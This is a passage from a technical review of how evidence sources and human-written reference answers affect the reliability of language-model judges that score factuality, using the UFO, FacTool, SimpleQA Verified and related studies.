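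Using the same a and b for every model does not improve separation, because it divides the gap and most of the noise by the same number. It also cannot fix a reversed ranking. When Fiedler applied Qwen's error rates to both models, Gemma's apparent deficit grew from 0.127 to 0.330. Using separate rates for each model brought the estimated gap close to zero, but the confidence interval was wide (−0.635 to 0.528) because a − b was only 0.09 for Gemma.

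PPI++, a more stable method, starts from the human labels for each model's answers and uses the judge's scores only to refine the estimate. It put Gemma ahead, though by 0.149 instead of 0.048. A reliable correction therefore needs human labels for every model compared, which are expensive.

### Tests with a known amount of error

Researchers can estimate how sensitive a metric is by adding errors to correct answers. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, using 100 questions with reference answers from Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries. They had a language model write five versions of each answer. The first was an accurate paraphrase, and each later version changed another group of facts, until only about 20 percent of the original details remained.

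For a question about American independence, the first change moved the date of the Declaration from July 4 to August 5, 1776. The next moved it to 1781. In the last version, the colonies escaped Spanish rule.

The researchers compared two types of metric, both with access to the reference answer. Six judges graded each answer as a whole from 1 to 5. The other metrics split the answer into claims and checked each one, either with RAGAS, a widely used evaluation toolkit, or with a small model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

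| Method | Correlation with error level (Pearson) | Agreement in ranking (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Six judges grading whole answers | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| RAGAS with GPT-4o mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Claim splitting with a small checking model | −0.82 and −0.83 | −0.96 and −0.94 |

A value of −1 is ideal because scores should fall as errors increase. The average RAGAS score fell steadily from 1 to about 0.2, in line with the share of facts that remained, as expected if a is close to 1 and b is close to 0. The scores of Prometheus 2, a model trained to grade answers, changed much less. It marked down some correct answers and failed to penalise many errors, which corresponds to a small a − b.

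Because every metric had the same reference answer, these differences come from the method of judging, not the evidence. The reference also contained every fact that the researchers changed, so coverage was complete by design. Each version differed from the next by roughly a fifth of the facts, whereas two competing models may differ by much less. The whole-answer judges may have done worse partly because they could give only five different scores.

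An average over claims can miss errors in an answer's key information. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025), researchers removed or falsified only that information, and metrics that assessed the whole response showed the errors most clearly. This is partly because one false claim among 30 lowers precision by only 0.03, even if that claim is the answer to the question.

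A metric should also ignore edits that leave the facts unchanged, because one that reacts to rewording may separate models by style rather than factuality. Of the metrics tested in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024), only one, which asked ChatGPT for a direct rating, consistently distinguished factual corrections from harmless rewording.

### Changing the evidence for the same claims

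Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, changed the evidence while keeping the claims and the judge the same. They used a 9-billion-parameter model to check 293 claims from three collections. FEVER contains claims based on Wikipedia, FEVER 2.0 adds claims designed to mislead fact-checking systems, and AVeriTeC contains real-world claims with evidence from the web.

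In one condition, the judge searched small stores containing only evidence that human annotators had selected, with about 50 passages for each Wikipedia collection. In the other, it searched the full collections, including 20.8 million Wikipedia passages, and accuracy was 17 to 29 percentage points lower.

| Claims | Accuracy with small stores | Accuracy with full collections |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 81.0% | 62.0% |
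| FEVER 2.0 | 74.2% | 57.0% |
| AVeriTeC | 65.0% | 36.0% |

On the two Wikipedia collections, the judge did about as well as before on claims that had evidence. Nearly all the loss came from claims whose correct label was "not enough information". The small stores often had nothing on their subjects, so the judge correctly declined to decide. In the full collection, it found related pages and usually called the claim supported or refuted. The researchers did not check whether the pages justified those verdicts.

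On AVeriTeC, the judge never received much of the evidence. For 60 of the 99 claims with cited web pages, at least one page was missing from the full collection. The evidence also changed form, from the annotators' written answers to web page text, so the size of the collection doesn't explain the whole fall.

The system sometimes gave a wrong verdict even when it had found the evidence. With the small stores, it made 62 errors on claims that had evidence, and in 56 of them the judge had the complete evidence. For example, given a passage describing a film as science fiction, the judge did not conclude that the film was not horror. In other cases its reasoning was right but it stated the opposite verdict. Automatic rules that checked the judge's verdicts also replaced some correct ones with "not enough information". With the full collections, the system made 90 errors on claims that had evidence,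 and in 65 of them the evidence was missing from the collection or the search had failed to find it.

These accuracy figures can't be converted directly into a and b, because they count confusing "refuted" with "not enough information" as an error, which would not change a model's score on most factuality metrics. AVeriTeC's 21 supported claims give the clearest estimate of a. The judge accepted 17 of them with the small stores and 14 with the full collections, so a fell from 0.81 to 0.67, though this is based on very few claims.

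Pavlíček and colleagues measured verdicts on individual claims, not rankings of models. They found that changing the evidence can change how often a judge is right, but their results don't show whether the errors fall equally on better and worse models. Finding that out requires scoring the same models' answers against several evidence sources.

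## What happened when four evidence sources were compared on the same models?

In February 2024, Huang and colleagues compared four evidence sources using answers that six language models wrote to the same 1,200 prompts. They scored the answers several times with a metric called UFO, changing the evidence but keeping the same judge. The basic setup used search results and the judge's own knowledge. On five of the six datasets, they could also add human-written evidence, supplied documents or both. The additions made UFO better at telling the models apart on two of those datasets and worse on three.

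The models and the judge, a ChatGPT model from November 2023, are long out of date. The scores are therefore little help in judging current systems, but the study's design and its weaknesses still matter to anyone choosing evidence for a metric.

### How UFO checks an answer

In UFO, the judge splits each response into claims, writes questions about each claim, and extracts each answer from the claim in fewer than ten words. For example, a sentence about someone's birth becomes "When was X born?" and the date the model gave.

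The judge also writes keywords for the whole answer, because a question can lose the context of the answer it came from. In one of the paper's examples, a question drawn from a text about an Oxfam charity shop was "What has led to a rise in demand for vinyl records?" Searching for that question alone returned pages about global music trends and nothing about the shop.

The judge then answers each question itself:

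1. It reads the passages from the first evidence source one at a time. For each passage it gives either a short answer or a code meaning "no answer".
2. If no passage in that source yields an answer, it moves to the next source.
3. Once it has an answer, it decides whether that answer is consistent with the model's. The fact scores 1 if so and 0 if not.
4. The score for the whole text is the average over its facts.

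FActScore and FacTool show the judge the claim next to the evidence, but UFO's judge looks up its answer without seeing what the model wrote, so a plausible claim is less likely to bias its answer.

The order of the sources matters because UFO keeps the first answer it finds. Take the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, which a judge in Min and colleagues' study wrongly accepted. UFO would generate a question about Oboh's nationality. If the first source is a document that describes him as a Canadian architect, the claim fails. If there is no such document and the search results don't help, the judge may guess from his name that he is Nigerian, and the claim passes. A wrong answer from an early source can also stop the judge from reaching a better source.

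### Six models and six datasets

The models were ChatGPT, Bing Chat (which searches the web before it answers) in its "precise" mode, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of the open models LLaMA and Vicuna. Each wrote about 200 items from each dataset. The prompt gave only a title and asked the model to introduce the topic from its own knowledge, with plenty of verifiable facts. For the news datasets, the models therefore wrote about events without having read the articles.

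UFO checked only part of what the models wrote. ChatGPT's answers to the Natural Questions items averaged 12 sentences but yielded an average of 5.6 facts, while LLaMA-7b's averaged 17 sentences and yielded 4.9. Across all models and datasets, the averages ranged from about three to six facts per answer.

Huang and colleagues tried five orderings of the evidence, all ending with search results and the judge's own knowledge. One used only those two sources. The other four began with human-written evidence, supplied documents, or both in either order. Most datasets came with only some of this evidence, so not every ordering was possible for every dataset.

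| Dataset | Items | Evidence added | Effect on discriminative power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Google queries | None | No comparison |
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine facts from several articles | Supplied documents | Weaker |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | Human-written answers | Much stronger |
| CNN/DM | News stories | Summaries and articles | Weaker |
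| Multi-News | News events covered by several articles | Summaries and articles | Weaker |
| MS MARCO | Questions typed into a search engine | Human-written answers and web pages that users clicked | Stronger, in either order |

The TruthfulQA result is the easiest to explain. Many of the misconceptions that its questions target appear repeatedly on the web, and a judge may have learned them. The people who wrote the reference answers, however, had checked these claims. On HotpotQA, Huang and colleagues suggest that a search engine finds more detail about the people and places in a question than the supplied documents contain.

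They explain the news results similarly, saying that the articles and summaries contain few specific facts, but that can't be the whole explanation. If an article doesn't answer a question, the judge should report no answer and go on to the search results, which leaves the score unchanged. An article can only distort the score when the judge takes an answer from it that doesn't settle the question. Suppose a model correctly writes that a storm damaged 1,200 homes, but the article was published on the first day and gives the number as "dozens". The judge extracts "dozens", marks the fact as inconsistent, and never runs the search. Pavlíček and colleagues' judge made much the same mistake with related pages. How often this happened in UFO is unknown.

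News articles may also be unusually poorly suited to this task. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) applied four factuality metrics to summaries, first with web evidence and then with only the source document. With only the document, accurate additions from elsewhere counted as unsupported. Scores for language models' summaries fell relatively little, because those summaries stay close to the document. The models in the UFO study had no source document to follow.

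On MS MARCO, human-written answers and clicked pages improved discriminative power by similar amounts, and the researchers conclude that either can replace the other. This conclusion is reasonable for that dataset, and it is useful because clicked pages cost much less to collect. But people wrote MS MARCO's answers after reading passages retrieved for the question, so the two kinds of evidence were likely to agree. They may not agree on datasets where experts write answers independently of any document.

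### What the abstract claims

These results don't fully support the claim in the paper's abstract that human-written evidence and supplied documents are "crucial" for most question-answering tasks. Human-written evidence improved discriminative power on both question sets where UFO used it. Supplied documents improved it on one question set and reduced it on another. UFO used neither source on Natural Questions, although that dataset has short answers written by people.

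The paper's conclusion goes further and says that open-domain questions, HotpotQA-style questions and expert-checked questions require "high-quality human-written evidence and model-retrieved reference documents". Only the expert-checked questions were tested with human-written evidence. For the other two types, the support for using documents comes from a separate experiment with pages that Bing Chat retrieved.

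The abstract describes search results and the judge's own knowledge as "essential" for news. Every ordering tested included both, so the experiment doesn't show how UFO performs without them. It shows only that placing articles and summaries ahead of them made UFO worse at telling the models apart.

### Search and memory in one prompt

The same problem affects the comparison among the four sources, because UFO never used search results or the judge's own knowledge alone. The two shared a single prompt that had the judge answer from the search snippets if it could and otherwise from memory. A gain from human-written evidence is therefore a gain over the two combined, and the study can't show how much each contributed.

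The prompt required the judge to list the snippets it had used to check a fact, or to return −1 if it had answered from memory. Counting these responses would have shown how often the judge relied on snippets rather than memory, but the published results don't include that count.

The mixture matters more because ChatGPT was also one of the six models evaluated. When the judge answers from memory, it is likely to share ChatGPT's mistakes and mark them as correct. Vicuna's developers trained it on people's conversations with ChatGPT, so it may benefit too. ChatGPT scored highest on five of the six datasets, and Vicuna-13b scored highest on the sixth, TruthfulQA. They may have been the most accurate models, but a judge that favoured answers that matched its own memory could produce the same ranking, and would do so consistently enough to improve the minority rate.

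FActScore, one of the metrics that the study compared with UFO, comes closest to testing evidence without search or memory. Huang and colleagues ran it on each dataset's reference material instead of Wikipedia and found its discriminative power relatively high. This suggests that such material can separate models without a search engine. But FActScore also extracts claims differently from UFO and gives its judge worked examples, so the evidence may not be the reason for the result.

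### Extra evidence for Bing Chat only

Bing Chat lists the web pages it consulted. In a second experiment, the researchers added those pages to the supplied documents, but only when scoring Bing Chat. They report that discriminative power improved on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA, slightly on CNN/DM, and hardly at all on MS MARCO. They infer from the TruthfulQA result that Bing Chat finds relevant pages even for confusing questions.

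The improvement can be explained by how Bing Chat was scored. Six models make 15 pairs, and the evidence did not change for the ten pairs without Bing Chat, so the whole improvement must come from the change in Bing Chat's score. A model that copies from a page will usually agree with that page, whether or not the page is right. UFO was therefore partly measuring Bing Chat's faithfulness to its own sources, while the other models were still checked against evidence they had not been given.

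Any change to one model's score can improve the curve. In the earlier worked example, Bing Chat and ChatGPT scored 0.752 and 0.762 on Natural Questions, and the minority share was 37 percent at zero tolerance. If the extra pages raised Bing Chat's score by 0.05, Bing Chat would overtake ChatGPT, and the minority share would fall to 9 percent. The metric would appear much better at telling the two models apart, even if Bing Chat's answers were no more accurate.

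On HotpotQA, the dataset's own documents made UFO worse at telling models apart, but the researchers report an improvement once Bing Chat's pages were included. This reversal is weak evidence about documents in general, because five of the six models were still judged against the original documents.

In a fair version, the judge would use the same pool of pages for every model, including those that Bing Chat found. The pages would then be an ordinary evidence source, and an improvement would be informative.

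### How certain are the differences?

Huang and colleagues plot minority rate against ties, without confidence intervals or significance tests. Each curve is based on six models and 200 items, so a small change in one score can move it noticeably. On MS MARCO, again assuming a standard deviation of 0.30, the published scores imply a minority rate of about 16 percent at zero tolerance. If ChatGPT's average had been one standard error higher, at 0.786, the rate would have been about 14 percent. Two orderings score the same answers, so they share some of this error, but a difference of one or two percentage points between their curves could easily be due to chance.

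The larger effects are more credible. The researchers call the gain on TruthfulQA "substantial", and the results on the two news datasets agree. A bootstrap over questions, repeated for each ordering, would have shown which of the smaller differences were reliable.

The printed algorithm resamples each model separately, which may also exaggerate the negative results. If some news articles contain good answers to nearly every question and others contain vague answers that lead to low scores for all six models, UFO would look less discriminative even with the same gaps between models on each item. Paired resampling might shrink the apparent harm from news articles and HotpotQA's documents, or leave it unchanged.

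Outsiders can't easily find out how the four evidence sources compared, because the public code from Huang and colleagues includes only 20 sample answers for each dataset and model, a tenth of the number scored.

### UFO and FacTool on the same answers

The study reports UFO and FacTool scores for all six models. UFO's scores come from the ordering that uses all four sources, starting with human-written evidence, although the Natural Questions dataset supplied neither of the first two. FacTool used only search results and its judge's own knowledge. If dataset evidence were the main thing that separates models, UFO's scores should be further apart than FacTool's.

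FacTool has the wider spread on five of the six datasets, and the two are practically equal on the sixth.

The table below also gives the number of model pairs (out of 15) that differ by more than 0.059, because a wide spread of scores doesn't by itself mean that a metric tells models apart. That is the gap needed for significance at the 0.05 level with 200 items, separate resampling and an assumed standard deviation of 0.30. These counts are rough estimates because the true standard deviations are unpublished and may differ between the two metrics.

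| Dataset | Spread, UFO | Spread, FacTool | Pairs above 0.059, UFO | Pairs above 0.059, FacTool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.152 | 0.296 | 11 | 10 |
| HotpotQA | 0.170 | 0.272 | 9 | 11 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.120 | 0.140 | 6 | 7 |
| CNN/DM | 0.096 | 0.133 | 4 | 7 |
| Multi-News | 0.119 | 0.118 | 7 | 5 |
| MS MARCO | 0.103 | 0.114 | 4 | 4 |

On Natural Questions, FacTool's scores are spread almost twice as widely as UFO's, but FacTool separates one fewer pair of models. Most of its spread comes from two models, ChatGPT at 0.776 and LLaMA-7b at 0.480, while the other four score between 0.596 and 0.658. Over all six datasets, UFO separates 41 of 90 pairs and FacTool separates 44.

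These numbers are consistent with the researchers' statement that UFO was more discriminative than FacTool in most orderings, because FacTool's scores may be noisier. The two metrics also extract and judge claims differently, so neither the table nor the curves isolate the effect of evidence. But the scores give no sign that human-written evidence and supplied documents produce large gaps between models that a search-based metric misses.

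The metrics also rank the models in opposite orders in 17 of the 90 pairs. On TruthfulQA, UFO ranks Vicuna-13b first with 0.717 and ChatGPT third with 0.662, while FacTool ranks ChatGPT first with 0.700 and Vicuna-13b second with 0.664. By the same rough standard, neither gap is significant, so the disagreement may be due to chance. Still, TruthfulQA is where human-written evidence improved discriminative power most clearly, and the study has no human verdicts on the models' answers to show which ranking is right.

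Consistency proves little about how well a metric checks facts. BARTScore, one of the older metrics in the comparison, had a notably low minority rate, even though it measures how probable one text is given another and was not built to check individual facts.

### Low correlations between the metrics

Across the five orderings, UFO's scores correlate with those of FacTool and FActScore at only about 0.26 to 0.31. These figures must describe agreement on individual answers, because correlations this low across six model averages would not produce the reported p-values below 0.01.

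Scores based on only a few facts are bound to correlate weakly. Suppose the true accuracy of answers averages 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and each of two metrics chooses five facts to check. Even with perfect judges, the metrics' scores would have a correlation of about 0.52. If each judge's a − b is 0.6, slightly better than the best judges that Godbole and Jia measured, and the average score stays the same, the correlation falls to about 0.25. Two imperfect metrics that measure the same thing could therefore be expected to have a correlation near 0.3, but that result is equally compatible with metrics that measure partly different things. Godbole and Jia also found that five other factuality metrics were inconsistent with one another.

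The correlations show that these metrics are not interchangeable for judging whether a particular answer is accurate. They provide much less evidence about model rankings, because averaging over 200 answers removes most of the noise.

Changing the evidence hardly affected UFO's agreement with FacTool and FActScore. Its Pearson correlation with FacTool was highest, at 0.296, when UFO used only search results and the judge's knowledge, which makes sense because FacTool also uses search. The correlation fell to 0.263 with human-written evidence and supplied documents together. With FActScore, it ranged from 0.269 to 0.283.

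Token use and running time were also close. UFO used 7 to 12 percent fewer tokens than FActScore and took 16 to 22 percent less time. Its token use ranged from 4 percent below FacTool's, when it checked human-written evidence first, to 12 percent above, when it checked supplied documents first. Short reference answers take few tokens to read and can settle a question early, while with documents the judge may have to read several long passages before it finds an answer or stops looking. None of these figures includes the cost of collecting the evidence, which is usually the largest expense for human-written answers.

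### The 2026 version of UFO

In March 2026, the same group published *Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models Using Multiple Plug-and-Play Fact Sources* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents UFO as a tool with a Python interface and a web demonstration that shows the verdict on each claim. Users can select sources, change their order and add their own. The built-in sources are human-written evidence, web search results and the judge's knowledge. Supplied documents are no longer a separate category, though users could presumably add them as a custom source.

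The paper also compares UFO with human annotators, which the 2024 study did not do, and reports "moderate consistency", but its abstract gives no figure. Even a precise figure would not show whether UFO ranks models correctly, because a judge can agree with people on most claims and still rank two models wrongly, as Fiedler's judge did. To test UFO's rankings, researchers would need to have people check answers from several models, then compare the resulting ranking with the one from each set of evidence.

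### Later comparisons of evidence

Nobody appears to have independently repeated the UFO experiment, or to have since measured minority rates and ties for different evidence sources. Several later studies score the same systems against more than one source. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the evidence source affected their results more than any of the five training methods they compared. *LLMpedia* (2026) compares two encyclopedias written by AI, LLMpedia and Grokipedia. LLMpedia's share of verifiably true claims was higher than Grokipedia's by 6.9 percentage points when Wikipedia was the evidence and by 2.9 points when the web was. This shows that the source can change the size of a gap, but two systems with no resampling are not enough to show which source separates systems more reliably.

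The nearest equivalent to UFO's design comes from solar-cell research. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) compared six systems on 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. All six used the same language model, Qwen3-14B, but differed in what information they could retrieve. One had no retrieval and answered 4.2 percent of questions correctly. Four searched the text of research papers and scored between 13.6 and 19.6 percent. The sixth could query a database of measurements and scored 52.6 percent.

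A program computed the correct answers from 45,441 device records, so the true order of the systems was known, unlike for UFO. Each judge graded every answer three times, once with the correct answer, once with the material the system had retrieved, and once with neither. Kendall's tau measures how closely the judge's ranking matches the true one.

| Judge | Evidence | Correct answers accepted (a) | Wrong answers accepted (b) | a − b | Tau |
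|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Correct answer | 97.7% | 0.1% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 66.8% | 8.9% | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | 69.3% | 11.1% | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | Correct answer | 83.4% | 10.3% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 59.1% | 30.1% | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 58.9% | 45.7% | 0.13 | 0.07 |

When given the correct answer, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked all six systems correctly. Retrieved material barely improved its verdicts, and a tau of 0.73 differs from one of 0.87 by the order of a single pair of systems. Qwen3-14B, the weaker judge, improved more with retrieved material but still put five of the 15 pairs in the wrong order.

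When Qwen3-14B judged answers without evidence, it ranked the system with no retrieval first, although that system was really the worst of the six. It accepted 67.9 percent of the system's wrong answers, which alone gives the system a score of 65 percent, against an average of 48.4 percent for all six. With 755 questions, a lead this large would appear in almost any resample, so it would count as a clear and reliable difference under the minority rate. UFO's curves could contain similar errors with no visible sign.

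The study also has limits. Many of the questions ask for a median or a count over dozens or hundreds of papers, which no judge could work out from eight passages, so retrieved text may do better on ordinary facts. Qwen3-14B also graded answers it had written itself. Each system's answers were checked against whatever that system had retrieved, so the evidence varied between systems, as it did for Bing Chat. The test with the correct answer avoids this last problem because every system's answers were checked against the same reference.

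## Do human-written answers separate models better?

A reference answer makes a judge's verdicts much more reliable, especially on questions the judge could not have answered itself. In the solar-cell study, a program computed the correct answers, but most tests rely on people to write them, which is expensive and sometimes introduces errors. Reference answers also tend to be short, which limits their use for checking long answers.

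### Comparing two texts

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 1,000 short factual questions. One asks for the date on which the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born. The judge receives the question, the reference answer (June 24, 1896) and the model's answer, then marks the model's answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. With the reference, the judge only has to check whether two texts give the same date, rather than get Racim's date of birth from memory or a search. Coverage is complete, so a and b depend on how well the judge compares the texts and on whether the reference is right.

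Some comparisons are still difficult. Haas and colleagues had a judge grade the same responses ten times and examined those on which its verdicts varied most. The judge had trouble with correct answers that added extra detail, approximate numbers and partial refusals. They revised the instructions so that the judge ignores anything beyond the direct answer. A response that lists several guesses without choosing one now counts as not attempted, so a model can't score by listing possibilities. They also added an acceptable range to the references for numerical questions. Under the old rules, a model lost the point for saying that Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,532 visitors in 2018, because the reference answer was 2,111,578.

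Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, tested an early form of this method. Three models answered 100 questions from each of three datasets, and the same models then graded all the answers against references. On every dataset, the judges' majority verdicts ranked the models in the same order as those of three human graders. However, many of the gaps between models were too small to be reliable with 100 questions. The study also didn't test grading without references, so it can't show how much the references helped.

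Later work measured agreement on a larger scale using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, had 54 models and three human experts grade 1,994 answers against references. The experts' agreement with one another averaged 0.80. By the study's criteria, 27 of the models matched or exceeded human consistency. One of them, Mistral NeMo, reached 0.77 with only 12 billion parameters, so a judge does not need to be especially large to compare an answer with a reference.

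### Judging with and without a reference

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a reference adds. The study used 200 questions: 40 on mathematics and reasoning from an existing benchmark, and 160 on business and finance that experts wrote for the study. Six models answered every question, and three analysts graded each of the 1,200 responses. The study excluded the 13 percent of cases in which the analysts reached no clear verdict.

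Five of the six models then acted as judges, grading responses with no reference, with an answer they had written themselves, or with a human-written answer. The researchers also separated the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. The table shows each judge's kappa with the analysts.

| Judge | All questions: no reference | Own answer | Human answer | Questions the judge got wrong: no reference | Own answer | Human answer |
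|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they had got wrong. Human-written references raised agreement on those questions to 0.56–0.81. On questions the judges had answered correctly, agreement rose less, from 0.23–0.62 to 0.43–0.74. A second set of prompts gave similar results.

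The judges also chose the better response in 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response. On questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, using its own answer as the reference lowered its kappa from 0.30 to 0.16, while using a human answer raised it to 0.83. Qwen 2.5 7B with human answers agreed with the analysts more than GPT-4o with its own answers did when grading single responses, and the two did about equally well on pairs.

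Part of the gain comes from the study's design. The study gave its analysts the same human-written answers and told them to grade as if those answers were correct. A judge that sees those answers will therefore agree with the analysts more often, even where an answer is wrong. Experts had checked each finance answer at least twice, so such errors are probably rare, but the figures measure agreement with the human-written answers as well as accuracy.

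The reference mattered because it was correct, and whether a human wrote it seems to have mattered little. GPT-4o answers that people had verified worked almost as well as human-written ones. When the researchers supplied wrong answers instead, the judges rejected many correct responses. A slightly wrong reference could be worse than an unrelated one or none at all.

Human answers also reduced self-preference, a judge's tendency to accept more wrong answers from itself than from other models. Self-preference matters for rankings because it gives the judge's own model a higher b than its competitors. Model-written answers don't fully solve the problem even when checked, since judges favoured their own responses more when they used their own answers as references.

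### How many questions does a reference save?

Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement on individual responses and did not compare model rankings, but their results allow a rough estimate of how human-written answers affect the separation between models. When half of the responses are correct, kappa equals a − b, the fraction of the true gap between two models that remains in their scores. The analysts marked about 52 percent correct, so the kappas for all questions are close to a − b.

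When scores are near 0.5, the number of questions needed to separate two models is inversely proportional to the square of a − b. With GPT-4o as the judge, the human-written reference raises a − b from 0.47 to 0.68, so separating the same two models takes about half as many questions. It takes less than a third as many with Llama 3.3 70B and about a seventh as many with Qwen 2.5 7B. These ratios assume that a judge makes errors at the same rate on every model, which is doubtful because of self-preference. Human answers may therefore help more than the ratios suggest when the judge is also one of the models being compared.

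Even perfect grading cannot reliably separate models with similar scores when the test is small. On the 160 finance questions, the analysts marked 68 percent of GPT-4o's responses correct and 52 percent of Phi-4's. The other four models scored between 35 and 46 percent. Only GPT-4o differs significantly from the next model in the ranking, because a gap must be about 11 points to be significant on a test of this size.

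### Separating the best current models

Short factual questions are cheaper to produce, so a test can include thousands of them. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a set of 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software. An AI agent generates them from published sources and people do the review and validation, so the references are not strictly human-written. With c correct and i incorrect answers to N questions, the score is

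100 × (c − i) / N

Partly correct answers and refusals count as zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score, 4.8, when the test launched in November 2025. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, lists GPT-6 Astra first with 44 on the version before the October 2026 revision. GPT-6 Astra at a higher effort setting and Claude Fable 5.1 both have 43.

These three results are too close to separate. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67 percent of the questions correctly, which implies it got about 24 percent wrong. Its score therefore has a 95 percent confidence interval of about ±2.2 points, and a gap between two models at this level must be about 3 points to be statistically significant. Paired resampling could lower that threshold.

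Jackson and colleagues run each model only once because scores varied little over ten repeated runs. The standard deviation was below 0.005, apparently on a scale from −1 to 1, which would be less than half a point. This includes only the variation in a model's answers to the same questions. The choice of questions adds a standard error of about 1.1 points.

The October revision removed questions that had become too easy, and most scores fell. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between scores on the public and private questions. The overall ranking is therefore stable, though neighbouring models may still change places.

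SimpleQA Verified has fewer questions (1,000), so its confidence intervals are wider. In 2025, Haas and colleagues reported accuracies from 10.2 to 55.3 percent for 13 models, without confidence intervals. The intervals are about ±3 points for the best models and ±2 for the worst. If each pair of models is tested separately, about 71 of the 78 pairs differ significantly, but only 6 of the 12 pairs with adjacent ranks do. Only 2 of those 12 do if the significance threshold is divided by 12 to correct for multiple tests.

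The test can easily separate successive generations of a model. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 54.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. But when Haas and colleagues let models search the web, scores were nearly perfect, so the same references no longer separated the models.

A clear gap between models on these tests may reflect how often each one guesses. Claude Opus 4 answered 19.2 percent of the SimpleQA Verified questions correctly, against 55.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it attempted only 35.5 percent of them. Of the questions each model attempted, Claude answered 54.1 percent correctly and Gemini 55.9 percent. Claude's figure may be inflated because it probably skipped harder questions, but much of the original 36-point gap comes from questions it declined to answer.

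According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82 percent of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2 percent. In August 2026 the research group retired its earlier scores and began adding an instruction that discourages refusals.

### Wrong and outdated references

SimpleQA Verified is a cleaned selection from the 4,326 questions in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Haas and colleagues first removed near-duplicates, including most of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and balanced the topics. They then removed 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions (12 percent) because the question was ambiguous or its sources disagreed. These removals, along with some corrected answers and the new ranges for numbers, raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4, an increase larger than its final lead of 3.3 points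 over GPT-5.

If wrong references affect all models equally, they have little effect on how the models rank. Suppose 5 percent of the references are wrong and no model gives the same wrong answers. The gap between any two models then shrinks by 5 percent, and a perfect model scores 95. As the best models approach that ceiling, a larger share of their apparent errors are errors in the references.

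Errors that favour particular models are more serious. Krumdick and colleagues took 40 reference answers from the older benchmark, all written by GPT-4, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. In one, GPT-4 calculated the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3 and concluded that its corners lay on a straight line. A model that makes the same mistakes as GPT-4 would gain points from such references. People can prevent this by checking the answers, which may be why expert-checked answers helped UFO so much on TruthfulQA.

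Even with correct references, a biased choice of questions can favour some models. When Haas and colleagues removed similar questions, they preferred to keep those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 then scored 3.5 to 4.4 points lower than on the original set, while o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher. GPT-4o was itself used to select questions, and the two Claude models are closely related to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The selection may therefore have created part of the gap between these models and the rest.

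Reference answers also go out of date. The grading instructions for SimpleQA Verified give the example of a paper with 120,000 citations, where answers from 118,000 to 122,000 count as correct. Once the real count passes 122,000, the grader will mark a current answer wrong and an older one right. Test designers can avoid this by asking only about facts that don't change or that are tied to a date, as *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) does in its test of models' memory.

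### Long answers

Suppose a model writes a short biography of Racim that contains 20 claims, and the reference gives only his date and place of birth. Only two of the claims can be checked against the reference. The other 18 might cover his teachers, his exhibitions and the books he illustrated. If the metric counts those 18 as unsupported, no biography of this length can score above 0.10. If it ignores them, a model can invent Racim's whole career without lowering its score.

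The remaining option is to check the 18 claims against another source, as UFO does. Suppose the judge makes no mistakes on the two claims in the reference, and a − b is 0.65 on the other 18, as for the broad source in the earlier example. The average a − b is then 0.685, which reduces the number of claims needed by only about 10 percent, because the other source still determines most of the score.

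*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* leaves open whether models that do well on short questions also write accurate long answers.

People can instead write a longer reference that lists the facts a good answer should include. Researchers call these facts nuggets, and the judge counts how many each answer contains. The 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation at TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems, scored answers this way. Its organisers found that fully automatic lists and verdicts ranked the systems in much the same order as mostly manual ones did.

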